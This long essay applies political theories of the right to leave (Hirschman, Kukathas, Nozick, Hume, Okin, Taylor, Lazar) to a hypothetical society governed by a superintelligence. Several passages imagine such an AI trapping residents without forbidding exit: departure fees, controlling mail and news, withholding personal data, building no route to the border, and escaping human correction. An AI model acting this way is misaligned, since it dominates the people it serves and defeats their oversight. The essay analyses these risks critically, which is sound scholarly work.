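# The right to leave a society run by a superintelligence

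## Exit, voice and an order run by a superintelligence

A right to leave, or right of exit, lets members of a group quit it without anyone's permission. Political theorists have long argued about such rights in religious communities, clubs, firms and states. Their arguments are also relevant to a superintelligence-run order, a kind of society that does not yet exist. In it, a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human or human organisation, would run the main institutions and infrastructure. Residents might be promised that they can leave whenever they choose. How much that promise would protect them depends partly on the AI and partly on how departures affect whoever stays in charge, which is an older question.

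Discussions of the older question usually start with the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), which is about firms, voluntary organisations and states. Hirschman never extended its ideas to a superintelligence, and few authors have tried to since. One exception is *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2025), which compares humans who can flee to a rival AI with humans who have no exit.

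### Hirschman's three terms

Every firm, union or government sometimes declines, and Hirschman wanted to know how the people in charge find out in time to repair the damage. Economists tended to answer that customers leave and sales fall, while political scientists looked to complaints, campaigns and votes. He thought each discipline had overlooked the mechanism the other studied.

Exit is leaving an organisation, service or state instead of trying to change it. Voice is trying to change it from within, by complaint, protest, vote or negotiation. In a later encyclopedia article, *Exit and voice*, Hirschman (2008) wrote that a person in an unsatisfactory relationship can withdraw from it or try to improve it through communication. He added that the person can also do both. A minister who resigns and publishes an angry letter, for example, uses both exit and voice.

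Managers see exit as a fall in the number of customers. If a bakery loses a fifth of its customers in a month, the owner knows that something has gone wrong, and the customers didn't have to organize, argue well or meet the owner to show it. The owner still has to guess whether they left because of the bread, the prices or the new bypass. If only a handful of people leave, the owner may not notice, and if everyone leaves at once, the bakery closes before anyone can fix the problem. Hirschman therefore thought that a firm does best with a mixture of alert customers, whose departure warns the managers, and inert ones, whose spending keeps the firm open while it improves.

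Voice conveys why people are dissatisfied, which exit does not. It ranges from faint grumbling to violent protest, and even a grumble may identify the problem, such as underweight loaves. But voice takes time and sometimes courage, and it often works only when many people join in, which tempts each of them to leave the effort to others. A manager who receives one loud complaint cannot easily tell whether it comes from a crank or from the only one of many unhappy people who bothered to write. Voice also requires someone with a reason to listen. Political scientists later modeled the framework as a formal game in which complaint has no effect unless the person complaining could also leave, though other scholars dispute this result.

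Loyalty, the third term, is the attachment that keeps people in an organisation when they could leave. Hirschman argued that it slows exit, so members who care about the organisation stay long enough to complain, and that it makes their threat to leave more effective, because everyone knows they would rather stay. Loyalty alone does not alert managers to a problem, because a loyal member who says nothing looks the same to them as a contented one.

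The political philosopher Brian Barry, reviewing the book in 1974, called loyalty an "ad hoc equation-filler", a term that Hirschman could adjust to fit almost any outcome. Barry also pointed out that Hirschman had treated two decisions as one: whether to leave and whether to speak. People can leave quietly, leave in protest, stay and complain, or stay and keep silent. Those who stay and keep silent make a society hard to judge from the outside, because they may be satisfied, afraid, acting out of habit or unaware that there is anywhere else to go.

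### The Nigerian railway

The puzzle behind the book came from Nigeria, where Hirschman had studied the railway in the 1960s as part of his work on development projects. Growers in the north sent groundnuts to the ports of Lagos and Port Harcourt, some 800 miles away. Trains should have an advantage over trucks in carrying bulky cargo that far, yet the railway was losing the traffic to trucks. According to the textbooks, losing customers to a competitor should have led the railway's managers to improve its service, but the service stayed bad.

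Hirschman pointed out that the state covered the railway's losses, so losing customers put little pressure on its managers. The shippers who minded most about delay and damage were also the first to switch to trucks. If trains had been the only way to the coast, those shippers would have complained to managers and ministers until something changed. The customers who stayed were the least inclined to complain. Exit was therefore too weak to force a reform, and it removed the people whose voice might have forced one. Hirschman concluded that the railway might have faced more pressure to improve if it had faced no competition.

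This is one observer's interpretation of one railway. Hirschman had no comparable railway without competition from trucks, and the Nigerian line also had political troubles, which he described. The case can't show how often freedom to leave makes things worse, but it does show that service can stay bad for years even when customers are free to leave. That casts doubt on the assumption that a right to leave will discipline whoever runs a society.

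Both halves of the explanation could plausibly apply to an order run by a superintelligence, although this extends Hirschman's argument and is not a finding. A superintelligence that did not need its subjects' work or taxes would be in much the same position as railway managers backed by the treasury. And if the people most alert to its faults left first, the remaining population would be easier to govern badly.

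### The scenario

Suppose a superintelligence runs the farms, delivers the food, balances the power grid, diagnoses illnesses and makes the medicines. Its courts settle disputes between neighbours, and its security forces enforce the judgments and guard the territory. Humans may still have newspapers, councils and elections of a kind, but when they and the AI disagree about something important, the AI's decision stands. One term of the agreement between the AI and the human population is that anyone may leave.

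Such an order could arise without anyone planning it. A briefing by the House of Lords Library, drawing on the International AI Safety Report of 2025, describes a "passive" loss of control, in which humans stop exercising appropriate oversight over AI systems. In that case the agreement might come late, as an attempt to set terms for a dependence that already existed. Humans might also set out to bargain. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, argues that trying to control advanced AI by force drives it towards deception, and proposes a "Synthetic Social Contract" in which humans and digital agents cooperate because both sides gain. Such a contract could include a right to leave.

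The term is appealing because a person can check it while understanding very little. Most things people might want from a superintelligence are hard to verify. If the AI cuts a district's supply of a medicine and gives its reasons, the residents may be unable to tell a sound reason from a merely persuasive one, because the AI knows far more about medicine and persuasion than they do. Engineers cannot yet solve this problem for them. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, finds "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times article *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

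Checking whether someone has left the order does not require following the AI's reasoning. If a woman tries to leave, her sister can confirm whether she now lives somewhere else or something has prevented her. People can also count how many residents set out and how many arrive, although they disagree about what such a count proves. The right also works for one person at a time, so a resident who wants to go does not have to win a majority or persuade the neighbours that life in the order is bad.

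The term "exit" alone doesn't settle whether people who leave may take their property, whether parents may take small children with them, or whether someone who fares badly outside may come back. People drafting a real agreement would have to argue over each of these points, and a superintelligence would probably argue better than they could.

### A promise about procedure and a promise about results

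A hospital can promise patients that they may leave at any hour and that they will get well. If a porter bars the door, any visitor can see that the hospital has broken the first promise. The second is harder to check, because it depends on what counts as getting well and on how the patient would have fared elsewhere, and the people best placed to judge are mostly the hospital's own doctors.

The right to leave is a promise about procedure. In its simplest form, a formal exit right, it is a rule that nobody may stop a person from leaving. A promise that people will live well is about results, and an AI could keep either promise while breaking the other. It could leave people hungry but free to go, or keep them healthy and amused but not let them leave.

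Even if a superintelligence governed well, that might not justify stopping people from leaving. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) gives one reason, though its argument is about AI decisions in general. It argues that even a technically correct AI decision lacks legitimacy without due process, because the AI has imposed an outcome through opaque reasoning, whereas an open society would have reached one by reasoning in public. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) focuses on the people governed. It imagines humans who let an AI choose their dinners, votes, partners and jobs to escape the fatigue of deciding, and it calls them "happy slaves". They may well be comfortable, but the objection is that people who have handed over every decision can no longer determine which goals to pursue.

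These are philosophical arguments, and a reader who cares only about welfare can reject them. For readers who accept them, they count against an agreement that promises only results. They give much less support to the idea that a right to leave would be enough. Due process requires a fair hearing in court, and someone who is free to leave can still be denied one. People who had lost the habit of making decisions would not regain it just because they could leave.

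### What counts as leaving

In a society run by a superintelligence, internal exit means moving between communities that all remain under the same superintelligence. It is like an employee who dislikes her manager transferring from her company's Leeds office to its Bristol office. She gets new colleagues and a new manager, perhaps a kinder one, but the same board sets her pay. The freedom to choose between, say, a devout community and a rowdy one could matter a great deal to residents.

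Hirschman's work suggests a weakness in internal exit. He described rival firms that share the same fault and trade unhappy customers, each gaining about as many as it loses. No manager sees sales fall, so nobody fixes the fault. Internal exit could follow the same pattern. If people are troubled by the AI's own conduct rather than a particular town's customs, they can move every year without reducing the number of people under its rule.

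Full exit means leaving both the superintelligence's authority and its services, much as an employee who resigns gives back the company laptop, car and flat. Many real departures would be only partial. A family living beyond the reach of the AI's courts but still dependent on its medicines would have a strong reason to avoid conflict with it.

The employee's outside option is the best job she could get if she resigned. For a resident of the order, it is the best life that person could have after leaving. An outside option can help someone who never uses it. An employee with a good offer may get a rise by mentioning it, while a colleague with the same contract and no offer has to take what the company gives. The same formal right to leave can therefore be worth a great deal to one resident and almost nothing to another.

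As of December 2026, no society is run by a superintelligence, and people disagree about whether one ever should be. On 30 November, the UK Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always retain control over AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). If governments succeeded in keeping humans in control, nobody would need a right to leave a society run by a superintelligence.

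People disagree about how much a clause guaranteeing the right to leave would be worth. Some see the right as the basic protection, while others think it is empty unless people have the means to go and a place to go to. Some argue that leaving puts no pressure on a ruler that does not need its subjects, and others that a say in how the order runs matters more than a way out of it. The disagreement depends on four questions: where people could go, whether dependence on AI-run infrastructure would make leaving impossible in practice, whether people would still want to leave and know that they could, and whether the number who leave shows that the AI is honouring the right.

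## The view that a right to leave is the basic protection

Some writers hold that a person who can leave a society needs few other guarantees. They start from the fact that people still disagree about how to live after centuries of argument. A monk and a nightclub owner could hardly agree on the rules for one town, but each might be content in a different town. On this view, a government doesn't have to work out which of them is right, as long as each can leave a town that doesn't suit them.

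### The liberal archipelago

The political theorist Chandran Kukathas gives the right to leave its most prominent place. In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), he argues that freedom of association is the fundamental principle of a free society. Freedom to dissociate follows from it, since people who cannot leave a group are not freely associating with it. Kukathas pictures society as islands in "a sea of mutual toleration", each with its own authorities. An island's elders may forbid private property and tell everyone when to pray, and outsiders may not intervene to reform them, but the elders may not stop anyone from leaving.

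Fagan (2006), in *Challenging the Right of Exit ‘Remedy’*, quotes Kukathas's claim that the right to leave a community is the individual's "only fundamental right". For Kukathas, people have this right whether or not the community recognises it, and every other right either derives from it or is granted by the community. He also describes it as a limit on authority, in that nobody is entitled to make people join a community or remain in it.

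Other liberals, such as Will Kymlicka, want the state to protect more than a right to leave. Kymlicka wants it to protect personal autonomy, which includes the capacity to question the traditions of one's community. Kukathas answers that many cultures don't prize autonomy and that even people who do often act on a whim or by accident, so a state that enforced it would impose one group's ideal on everyone else. Critics such as the philosopher Susan Moller Okin doubt that girls from strict communities can make much use of a right to leave, but for Kukathas, wanting to leave is enough to use that right, even without a good reason.

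### Nozick's framework for utopia

The philosopher Robert Nozick reached a similar arrangement by asking what a utopia would be. As Essential Scholars' *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) explains, he thought people differ too much for any one community to be ideal for all of them. He proposed a framework in which people could found, join and leave many voluntary communities. These would exist within a minimal state, which would protect people's rights and do little else.

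Nozick based the idea on a thought experiment in which anyone can create a world by imagining it, and the inhabitants of each new world have the same power. Those who dislike a world can imagine a better one and move there. As Bader explains in *The framework for utopia*, a world in this model is stable if none of its inhabitants can imagine another world that they believe to be stable and would rather live in. A world is a utopia if and only if it is stable. Because the inhabitants judge by their own standards, there will be many utopias, and a world that suits one person perfectly may be unbearable to another.

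In real life, communities take the place of imagined worlds, and people's movement between them filters out the worse ones. Nozick doubted that anyone could design the ideal community in advance, so he thought people would have to try communities out, leave those that disappointed them and improve the promising ones. Econlib's *Subversive Innovation* describes this as a process of discovery that competition for members speeds up. A commune with a vicious founder would lose members to communes without one, but the subjects of a compulsory state might have to live under such a founder until the founder died.

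The filter works well only under certain conditions. Bader points out that staying is a sign of a good community only if moving is no burden and nobody is coercing the members. If a family stays because moving would cost a year's wages, its staying is weak evidence that the town is good. The thought experiment also forbids specifying what the inhabitants of a new world prefer. Without that rule, a dreadful world would count as a utopia if its inhabitants were imagined to adore it. A superintelligence that shaped what its residents wanted would be doing what the rule forbids.

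Nozick thought a choice could be free even if none of the options were attractive. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagines 26 women and 26 men, where everyone ranks the members of the opposite sex in the same order. Once the more desirable people have paired off, the last woman and the last man can only marry each other or stay single. Nozick says they still marry voluntarily, because the others were within their rights when they chose someone else. By the same reasoning, a resident who stays in a society run by a superintelligence because life outside is poor might be staying voluntarily. But if life outside was poor because the AI had taken the best farmland without any right to it, the decision to stay would not be voluntary by Nozick's test.

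### Alexander's wizard

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander worked out how an archipelago might be governed in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), a post on the blog Slate Star Codex. He begins with the liberal rule that people may do as they like unless they harm others. If only violence and theft count as harm, the rule leaves out much that people reasonably care about, such as the effect of tobacco advertising. If indirect harms count too, everyone can find a reason to ban what their neighbours do, so the arguments never end.

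Alexander proposes letting people who disagree live under different rules. In his story, a wizard reveals an unknown archipelago and gives a free ship to any group large enough to start a colony. Conservative Christians set one up, and some dieters set up another where nobody may leave an open box of doughnuts in the doctors' lounge.

The wizard then helps set up a central government called UniGov, which gains more powers as Alexander works through the difficulties. It has an army to stop communities from invading each other. It acts on harms that cross borders, such as carbon emissions that threaten other islands, and it prevents communities from broadcasting to places that don't want their media. A daughter who wants to leave "Christiantopia" can walk into a UniGov embassy and get a free ticket out. UniGov burns the city down if anyone in Christiantopia threatens her or her family.

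Alexander worries most about children, who may not know they can leave or may believe that leaving is wicked. UniGov therefore enforces strict laws on child-rearing and sends every child a teacher, who describes the other communities and explains where to ask for a ticket. Most communities may turn newcomers away, but the capital, which UniGov runs itself, has to let anyone in. Alexander also considers extra taxes for parents who use one community's expensive schools and then move somewhere cheaper.

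UniGov has an army, a compulsory class for every child and the power to tax people who leave, though he says it does very little. It needs most of these powers to make leaving a real possibility. On Kukathas's islands, by contrast, a child might never hear that the other islands exist.

Alexander himself doubts that many people would leave. Americans can move to another state by renting a room there, and many could move to Canada, but few do either for political reasons. They have homes, friends and jobs where they are. He offers the archipelago as a pure case to compare real societies with, and doubts it is a practical solution.

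The philosopher Kevin Vallier makes a more modest claim in *Exit, Voice, and Public Reason* (2018), that exit should supplement public deliberation. Public reason liberals hold that a legal order must be justifiable to all its citizens, and they rely on deliberation to make it so. Vallier argues that people who leave a legal order they think can't be justified to them put pressure on the state to change its laws, and that this sometimes works better than deliberation. He looks to federalism to make leaving possible.

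However, moving within a federation is internal exit. A family that moves from Ohio to Michigan may put some pressure on Ohio, but none on the federal government. In a paper on competitive federalism, the economist James Buchanan (1996) wanted people to have external exit as well.

### When people cannot follow the ruler's reasoning

These arguments might be stronger if the ruler were a superintelligence, though none of them was about that case. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of legitimate government assume rulers and ruled can roughly follow each other's reasoning. Nobody had to state the assumption, because every ruler so far has been human. Rost drops it by considering a superintelligence with a limited constitutional mandate, and asks whether it could meet six requirements.

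| Requirement | What it means | Rost's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Citizens have grounds to accept its authority | Fails; needs new political theory |
| Accountability | It explains itself, answers for its decisions and faces sanctions | In doubt; depends largely on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Humans can correct it or shut it down | In doubt; depends on technical progress |
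| Non-domination | It has no unchecked power to interfere in people's lives | Fails; needs new political theory |
| Subsidiarity | It decides only what lower levels of government cannot | Fails; better institutions might help |
| Institutional resilience | Government can carry on if it breaks down | Fails; better institutions might help |

Legitimacy fails because citizens cannot assess reasons beyond human understanding, even with full access to them. Non-domination fails because the gap in ability itself gives the AI power over people, however kindly it behaves. Subsidiarity is hard to maintain when the AI does nearly everything better, since legislatures will have good reasons to keep giving it more work. A single AI at the top is also a single point of failure.

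Rost's hypothetical AI at least tries to carry out its mandate, and humans have a constitutional power to override it. An order in which the AI has the final say on everything important would presumably do worse. Its safeguards would also be less independent of each other than those of human institutions. A central bank that explains its decisions badly may still have to answer to legislators who understand inflation. Rost argues that with a superintelligence, legitimacy, accountability and non-domination fail together, because each depends on people's ability to evaluate what the AI is doing.

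An advocate of exit might propose leaving as the remedy, though Rost does not. A resident who has lost every argument with the AI about its water policy can still leave. In *Voting with Your Feet* (2011), the political scientist Mark Warren argues that exit in human societies can be an easy and effective form of power, particularly for people who have no voice. The legal scholar Ilya Somin compares exit with voting. The Federalist Society's *Book Review* of Somin's *Free to Move* explains that a single ballot almost never decides an election, so voters have little reason to inform themselves. People choosing where to live have a much better reason, because they will get what they choose.

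The resident still has to decide whether she would be better off outside. She can judge part of this herself, since she knows whether she is hungry or frightened without studying the AI's reasoning. But suppose the AI tells her that a fever is spreading beyond the border and that her current treatment is preventing an illness she would otherwise develop in ten years. If both claims are true, she should probably stay, but she can't check either of them from home.

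Rost raises this difficulty in discussing the philosopher Joseph Raz, who thought an authority could be legitimate if following it helped people do what they already had reason to do. People could judge that from its track record without understanding how it reached its decisions. Rost replies that people can't judge a track record without a credible idea of what would have happened otherwise. A superintelligence could change the conditions people would need to compare and influence the measures they used. Someone comparing life inside the society with life outside it faces much the same problem.

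A settlement beyond the AI's control would help someone decide whether to leave, because a cousin living there could write to her about it. Those letters would be better evidence than any forecast. But the AI could withhold them if it carried the post, or make the news bad by buying up the settlement's grain. Leaving is still easier than contesting the AI's decisions, since she can act on a hunch and needn't win an argument. This advantage is limited, though, because the AI may control much of what her hunch is based on.

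### Who guards the right

The view therefore requires several places outside the ruler's control where people can go. If there is only one, Nozick's filter has little to select from. It also requires a guardian, other than the ruler, to prevent the ruler from blocking their exit.

Kukathas's *Two Constructions of Libertarianism* (2009) shows how awkward this second requirement is even among humans. It describes two societies that both ban aggression. In the Federation of Liberty, communities leave each other alone. Nobody has to send a runaway back, but outsiders may not break in to free people whom a community is holding, so even slavery could survive. In the Union of Liberty, a central court with final authority decides when outsiders may intervene. That court could free the captives, but Kukathas thinks the most powerful groups would probably take control of it and impose their own views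 on dissenters.

Kukathas chooses the Federation, without much enthusiasm, because he would rather live with some abuses than create a greater power to stop them. *A Critical Commentary on Kukathas's 'Two Constructions of Libertarianism'* (2012) disputes this choice and rejects his argument that a monopoly legal system is inevitable. In a society run by a superintelligence, however, the greater power would already exist, and people would be trying to leave it.

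For internal exit this might not matter much. An AI that didn't care whether people lived in a devout town or a rowdy one could do UniGov's job, handing out tickets and stopping the elders from interfering. The towns would also find the AI much harder to capture than a human court. Full exit is different, because someone who wants to get away from the AI altogether would have to ask the AI itself for a ticket out. Bader notes that people in Nozick's framework likewise can choose their community but not the framework itself.

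Humans could appoint a guardian of their own, perhaps a court with observers at the border. It could at least tell everyone if the AI broke its promise. But Rost argues that a formal power to override the AI is not enough if humans cannot use it in practice. A human court that ordered the AI to open a road would have to rely on the AI's security forces to clear it.

The AI might also restrain itself, as powerful people occasionally have. Rost gives the example of Cincinnatus, who became dictator of Rome in 458 BC, resolved a military crisis in sixteen days, and then resigned. But a Roman dictator was not vastly more capable than other Romans, lived among people who expected him to step down, and would have faced consequences if he had refused. Rost leaves open the possibility that a superintelligence would keep its word anyway, perhaps because it had concluded that human trust was worth having.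 People would then depend on the AI's good character, though the right to leave was meant to protect them if its character turned out to be bad.

The remaining possibility is another superintelligence. Rost suggests that several AIs with different objectives might check each other, and Thompson, in comparing humans with and without an exit, assumes there is a rival AI to flee to. This would be closer to Kukathas's federation, in which no authority is pre-eminent. A rival strong enough to deter the first AI could protect people as they leave and might welcome them, but it might instead prefer good relations with the first AI. Two rulers who keep losing people to each other can stop the losses by agreeing to send them back, and people who have already set out might not learn of the agreement until they reach the border.

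## The view that a right to leave is empty without the means and a place to go

Even if the ruler keeps its promise to let people leave and no neighbouring power sends them back, some people would still be unable to go because they have no money, couldn't earn a living elsewhere or have nowhere to live. Critics of the archipelago think a formal exit right does little for these people. The critics want an effective exit right, which adds the knowledge and means to leave and a liveable place to go.

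### Hume's peasant and Hume's ship

The objection is much older than the archipelago. In the eighteenth century, people who based government on consent had to explain why those who had never agreed to a government should obey it. One answer was that anyone who stays under a prince when he could leave has tacitly agreed to obey. David Hume rejected this answer in *Of the Original Contract* (1748). He asks whether anyone can seriously say that a poor peasant is free to leave his country when he knows no foreign language or customs and lives from day to day on small wages. One might as well say, Hume argues, that a man consents to a captain's rule by staying on a ship, though others carried him aboard while he slept and he would drown if he jumped off.

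The two men have different problems, and solving one man's problem would not help the other. The peasant has countries to go to, but he can't afford the journey and would struggle to live there if he arrived. The passenger could leave the ship without money or a foreign language, but he has nowhere to go except the sea.

Hume also thought that staying could express consent only if people believed they had a choice, and that most people believe they owe allegiance by birth. His best example of tacit consent is a foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its ruler and its laws. Adults who accepted an agreement with a superintelligence might resemble that foreigner, but their grandchildren would be more like the man who woke up on the ship, because they would be born under an agreement they hadn't accepted.

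The argument shows that staying is not consent when leaving would ruin or kill a person, but it doesn't show that the ruler is unjust. Hume's captain may be a fine sailor who feeds the man well and had no part in carrying him aboard. Hume called consent the best foundation a government could have, but thought it had hardly ever existed, so governments needed some other foundation too. A superintelligence might therefore govern people well even if they had no way out, but it couldn't cite their presence as proof that they had accepted its rule.

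The philosopher Michael Otsuka imagines a world in which staying might count for much more. The Crooked Timber post *Libertarianism without inequality (6)* (2004) describes it as an enormous archipelago with more highly habitable islands than anyone needs, and fast, cheap travel between them. Otsuka suggests that if people there choose to remain in a hierarchical or even oppressive society, respect for their choices may require everyone else to accept it as legitimate. Anyone who wants to treat residence under a superintelligence as consent would have to show that the residents live in similar conditions.

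### The people with most reason to leave

Nobody made Hume's peasant ill-equipped to leave, but Susan Moller Okin thought that some communities make their daughters so. In *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002), she argued for realistic rights of exit in place of formal ones. A community can give boys and girls the same right to leave but prepare only the boys to use it. A girl who leaves school early, marries young and learns to put her family's wishes first may reach adulthood with no income of her own and little idea how to get one. Okin concluded that such a girl is not substantively free to leave and does not have an equal chance with her brother to use the right they share.

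Fagan adds an obstacle that schooling and money might not remove. He distinguishes three ways a culture can constrain its members. It can forbid what they want to do. It can permit the act but penalize it, for example by banishing a woman who refuses an arranged marriage. Or it can shape people so thoroughly that they would lose their sense of who they are if they left. He thinks advocates of exit rights have allowed for prohibitions and penalties but overlooked the effect on identity.

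Fagan's main example comes from Sawitri Saharso's research on Hindustani women in the Netherlands whose husbands abused them. Dutch law gave these women the same right to divorce as everyone else. But by Saharso's account, their families had taught them to obey their husbands unconditionally, their standing as adult women depended on being married, and parents who took a daughter back faced disgrace. A wife who left would probably lose her whole community, and Fagan asks what she would be exiting into. The upbringing that taught her to endure the abuse also made it harder to leave, so the people a community harms most may be the least able to get out. Fagan also objects to relying on each woman to complain for herself, because observers can then mistake her silence for satisfaction.

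The example concerns one community and doesn't establish a general law. Fagan accepts that marriage doesn't harm most Hindu women in this way, and that many people leave the communities they grew up in and do well. Other feminist scholars object that accounts like his present women as passive victims. Severe mistreatment can also drive people to leave, since they have less to lose. But the case shows that people with the same legal rights can have very unequal chances of using them. Fagan wants to keep the right of exit and rewrite it to include the conditions people need to use it.

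A similar pattern could appear under a superintelligence that treated every request to leave the same way. If its courts wrongly took a woman's savings, she would have a better reason to leave than her neighbours, but less money to do it with. A rich neighbour who merely disliked the style of the AI's buildings could leave within a week.

### A right to leave and a fair cost of leaving

People who manage to leave may still lose more than they should. In *Rights of Exit*, Green (1998) cites *Hofer v. Hofer*, a 1970 Canadian case in which a Hutterite colony, a religious community that owns its property in common, expelled two members. They sued for a share of the communal assets, but the Supreme Court of Canada refused, upholding the colony's religious autonomy. The dispute was over what they could take with them, not whether they could leave.

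Rouméas (2023), in *The right to a fair exit*, combines both concerns in a right to end an association without "excessive and undue costs". An excessive cost is more than a person can reasonably bear. An undue cost is one that should not fall on the person leaving, even if they could bear it. If a family builds a house and the ruler keeps it when they leave, they may cope well and still have a complaint. Rouméas wants the two sides to share the costs of separation fairly, much as a court might divide them in a divorce.

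Kukathas denies that high costs take away the right to leave. He grants that leaving can be extremely costly, but says the individual may still be free to decide whether to accept that cost. Mises Review's *The Inviolable Conscience* (2005) quotes him as writing, "The magnitude of the cost does not affect the freedom". His example is an employer who raises a worker's wages to keep her. She now has more to lose by resigning, but it would be absurd to say that the employer has wronged her.

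Green replies that people can freely take large risks, but that the issue is whether leaving a group is so much less risky than leaving a state that the group's members need no rights except the right to leave. Few people think a citizen can do without a fair trial because she is allowed to emigrate. A society run by a superintelligence, with its own courts, security forces and territory, would be far more like a state than a church, so by Green's test its residents would need other rights too.

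Baccarini and Perhat (2021), in *Living According to Conscience*, answer the wage example with an imaginary woman called Meliha, who finds her closed community's way of life unjust. At first she stays because she doesn't know other communities exist. Then they suppose she finds out. The journey would probably kill her, and if she survived, she would lack the skills to live decently among strangers, because her community never let her acquire them. They say every choice has drawbacks, but all of Meliha's prospects outside are miserable because of the community's deliberate policies.

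A little arithmetic shows why it matters who sets the cost. Say that life inside the order is worth 100 to a resident, life outside would be worth 70, and moving would cost her 10. She will leave once life inside falls below 60. If the AI improves her life from 100 to 120, she has more to lose by going, but she would still leave at 60. That is Kukathas's pay rise. If the AI instead imposes a departure fee worth 30, she will now put up with anything down to 30. In general, she stays as long as

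S ≥ O − C,

where S is the value of staying, O is the value of her outside option and C is the cost of getting there. A ruler that controls C can choose how badly it may treat her before she goes. It can get the same result by making O worse.

Kukathas's reply therefore works best when what deters a resident from leaving is a better offer to stay, or something like a mountain range, which nobody put there to keep her in. It works badly when the ruler whom the right is supposed to restrain also decides how hard it is to leave. A ruler who charges a high enough fee can keep everyone in without forbidding anyone to go. Kukathas prohibits slavery and physical coercion, but a fee, a forfeited house or a deliberately useless education involves neither. He could still insist that the resident is free to leave in his sense of the word, but she would have almost none of the protection that the agreement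 offered her.

### Whether a rival ruler is enough

The outside option also depends on who governs the other places. The philosopher Seth Lazar argues in *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024) that existing social networks, search engines and AI chatbots govern their users, because they set and enforce the rules by which people deal with each other. One objection is that this power needs no special justification, since a user who dislikes one platform can move to another.

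Lazar replies that staying gives a ruler authority only if people have reasonable alternatives. Most people would lose too much by giving up all such services, so their continued use does little to show that the ruler has authority. The alternative would have to be another platform that lets them do the same things and is itself well governed, because a choice between two awful regimes can't give authority to either.

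He also points out that it would be unfair to let a careless platform defend itself by saying that its users could have gone to a rival that spends heavily on fair procedures. The careless platform would gain legitimacy from the rival's spending without spending its own money. A superintelligence could use a better-behaved rival in the same way. Instead of improving its courts, it could answer each complaint about them by pointing to the excellent courts in the rival's society.

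Lazar's standard requires B to satisfy every test of legitimate government, so the argument from exit first needs a full account of legitimate government, as he says himself. A less demanding standard might be enough for a society run by a superintelligence. A farming village with an informal council might be a reasonable alternative for people who wanted to live that way, even if its procedures failed some of those tests. Under either standard, having a second AI to flee to doesn't make the first one's rule acceptable if people have good reason to fear both.

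Platforms also show how leaving can get harder the longer people stay, even if no one charges a fee. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), a study of the Keep4o movement of AI users, draws on an argument by Engels about data that people can't take with them. Users who have put years of information into a service lose it if they switch, so they have less bargaining power when the price or quality changes. A superintelligence that held a resident's medical history, her work and thirty years of correspondence could make it hard for her to leave just by not giving her a copy.

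### Paying people to leave

If people can't afford to leave, an obvious remedy is to pay for their exit. The political theorist Robert Taylor defends this remedy in *Exit Left* as a way to reduce domination. Following the philosopher Philip Pettit, he says that one party dominates another when it can interfere in the other's choices at will and with impunity. A kindly master dominates a slave he never beats, because he could beat the slave tomorrow and nobody would stop him.

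One person can interfere with another without dominating them. Taylor borrows Pettit's example of a man who gives a friend the key to his drinks cupboard and tells her not to return it without a day's notice. When he begs for the key that evening and she refuses, she is interfering with him on his own instructions. By this standard, a superintelligence that limited people's choices only as they had asked would not dominate them, as long as they could make it follow those instructions.

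Pettit relies mainly on voice to keep power in check, through elections, courts and protest. Taylor thinks that republican theorists, including Pettit, have neglected exit. *‘I’m Outta Here’* (2021) agrees and argues that being able to leave easily can be essential protection. Taylor thinks exit restrains arbitrary power fully only when leaving is legal, when people have the means to leave and when the potential abuser would lose something if they did. A violent husband may start to behave better if his wife can get a divorce, has a job and a safe place to stay, and would be a real loss to him. She may then never have to leave, provided he believes that she could.

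Taylor expects the weakest people to be hurt at first as leaving gets easier, and then helped. When leaving is almost impossible, everyone is stuck together, including the people who complain most effectively. When it becomes possible but expensive, the well-off leave and take their influence with them, as Hirschman's most demanding rail customers did, and the people left behind are worse off. If the cost keeps falling, even the poorest can leave or credibly threaten to, and their position improves. Taylor thinks they might end up safer than when nobody could leave.

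Taylor's remedy is to keep making it easier to leave, with most of the help going to people who have least. He suggests information, travel and relocation vouchers, and a basic income. For schools, he would let parents take their child's share of the budget to another school, with a larger share for poor families, so that a bad school would lose money with every pupil who left. He cites a 2013 Stanford study in which poor pupils at charter schools, publicly funded schools that parents choose, made faster progress in reading and maths than their counterparts at ordinary public schools. The study is evidence that choice can help poor children who use it, but it is much weaker evidence about what happens to the children who stay, which is the part of his claim that most needs support.

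Someone might prefer to keep everyone in the same institution, so that the rich have to fight for improvements that also help the poor. Taylor answers that this is rarely possible, because the rich nearly always find a way out, so the choice is between exit for some people and exit for all. A superintelligence, however, might be able to keep everyone in, and letting only some people leave could then do harm. If an AI offered places outside only to people with ten years' savings, it could call this a generous first step, and it would also lose its best-informed critics.

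### Which conditions a superintelligence could meet

Taylor's remedy depends on someone other than the abuser paying, as when the state funds a shelter for a wife abused by her husband. He is much less confident about escape from the state itself. He thinks exit can discipline cities and provinces but puts little pressure on national governments, because hardly anyone except large companies and a global elite can easily leave a country. A superintelligence running a whole society would be even harder to discipline through exit, with no higher authority to fund departures. Applying his three conditions to it goes beyond anything he wrote, but they show which parts of an effective exit right an AI could simply provide.

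Making exit legal would be the easiest part. An AI could easily announce that anyone may go, and observers could see whether guards turned people back. But the AI would also have to give up its authority over those who left. Sharp, writing about the right to emigrate, points out that people who physically leave a state do not necessarily shed their obligations to it. Hume similarly described colonists who sail to an empty land hoping to recover their freedom and find that their prince still claims them as subjects. He also thought a prince who saw large numbers leaving would have good reason to stop them, to keep his kingdom from being depopulated. An AI might likewise allow exit while few people wanted it and find a respectable reason to forbid it later.

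An AI might also keep people in without forbidding anything. Lazar imagines a virtual city called Pre-Emptopolis, whose designers make unwanted acts impossible. Residents can't steal, so the city needs no law against theft, and its rulers don't have to tell people what the rules are. An AI that planned a real territory's roads and built its vehicles could do something similar by providing no route to the border, and it could still truthfully say that it had never stopped anyone from leaving.

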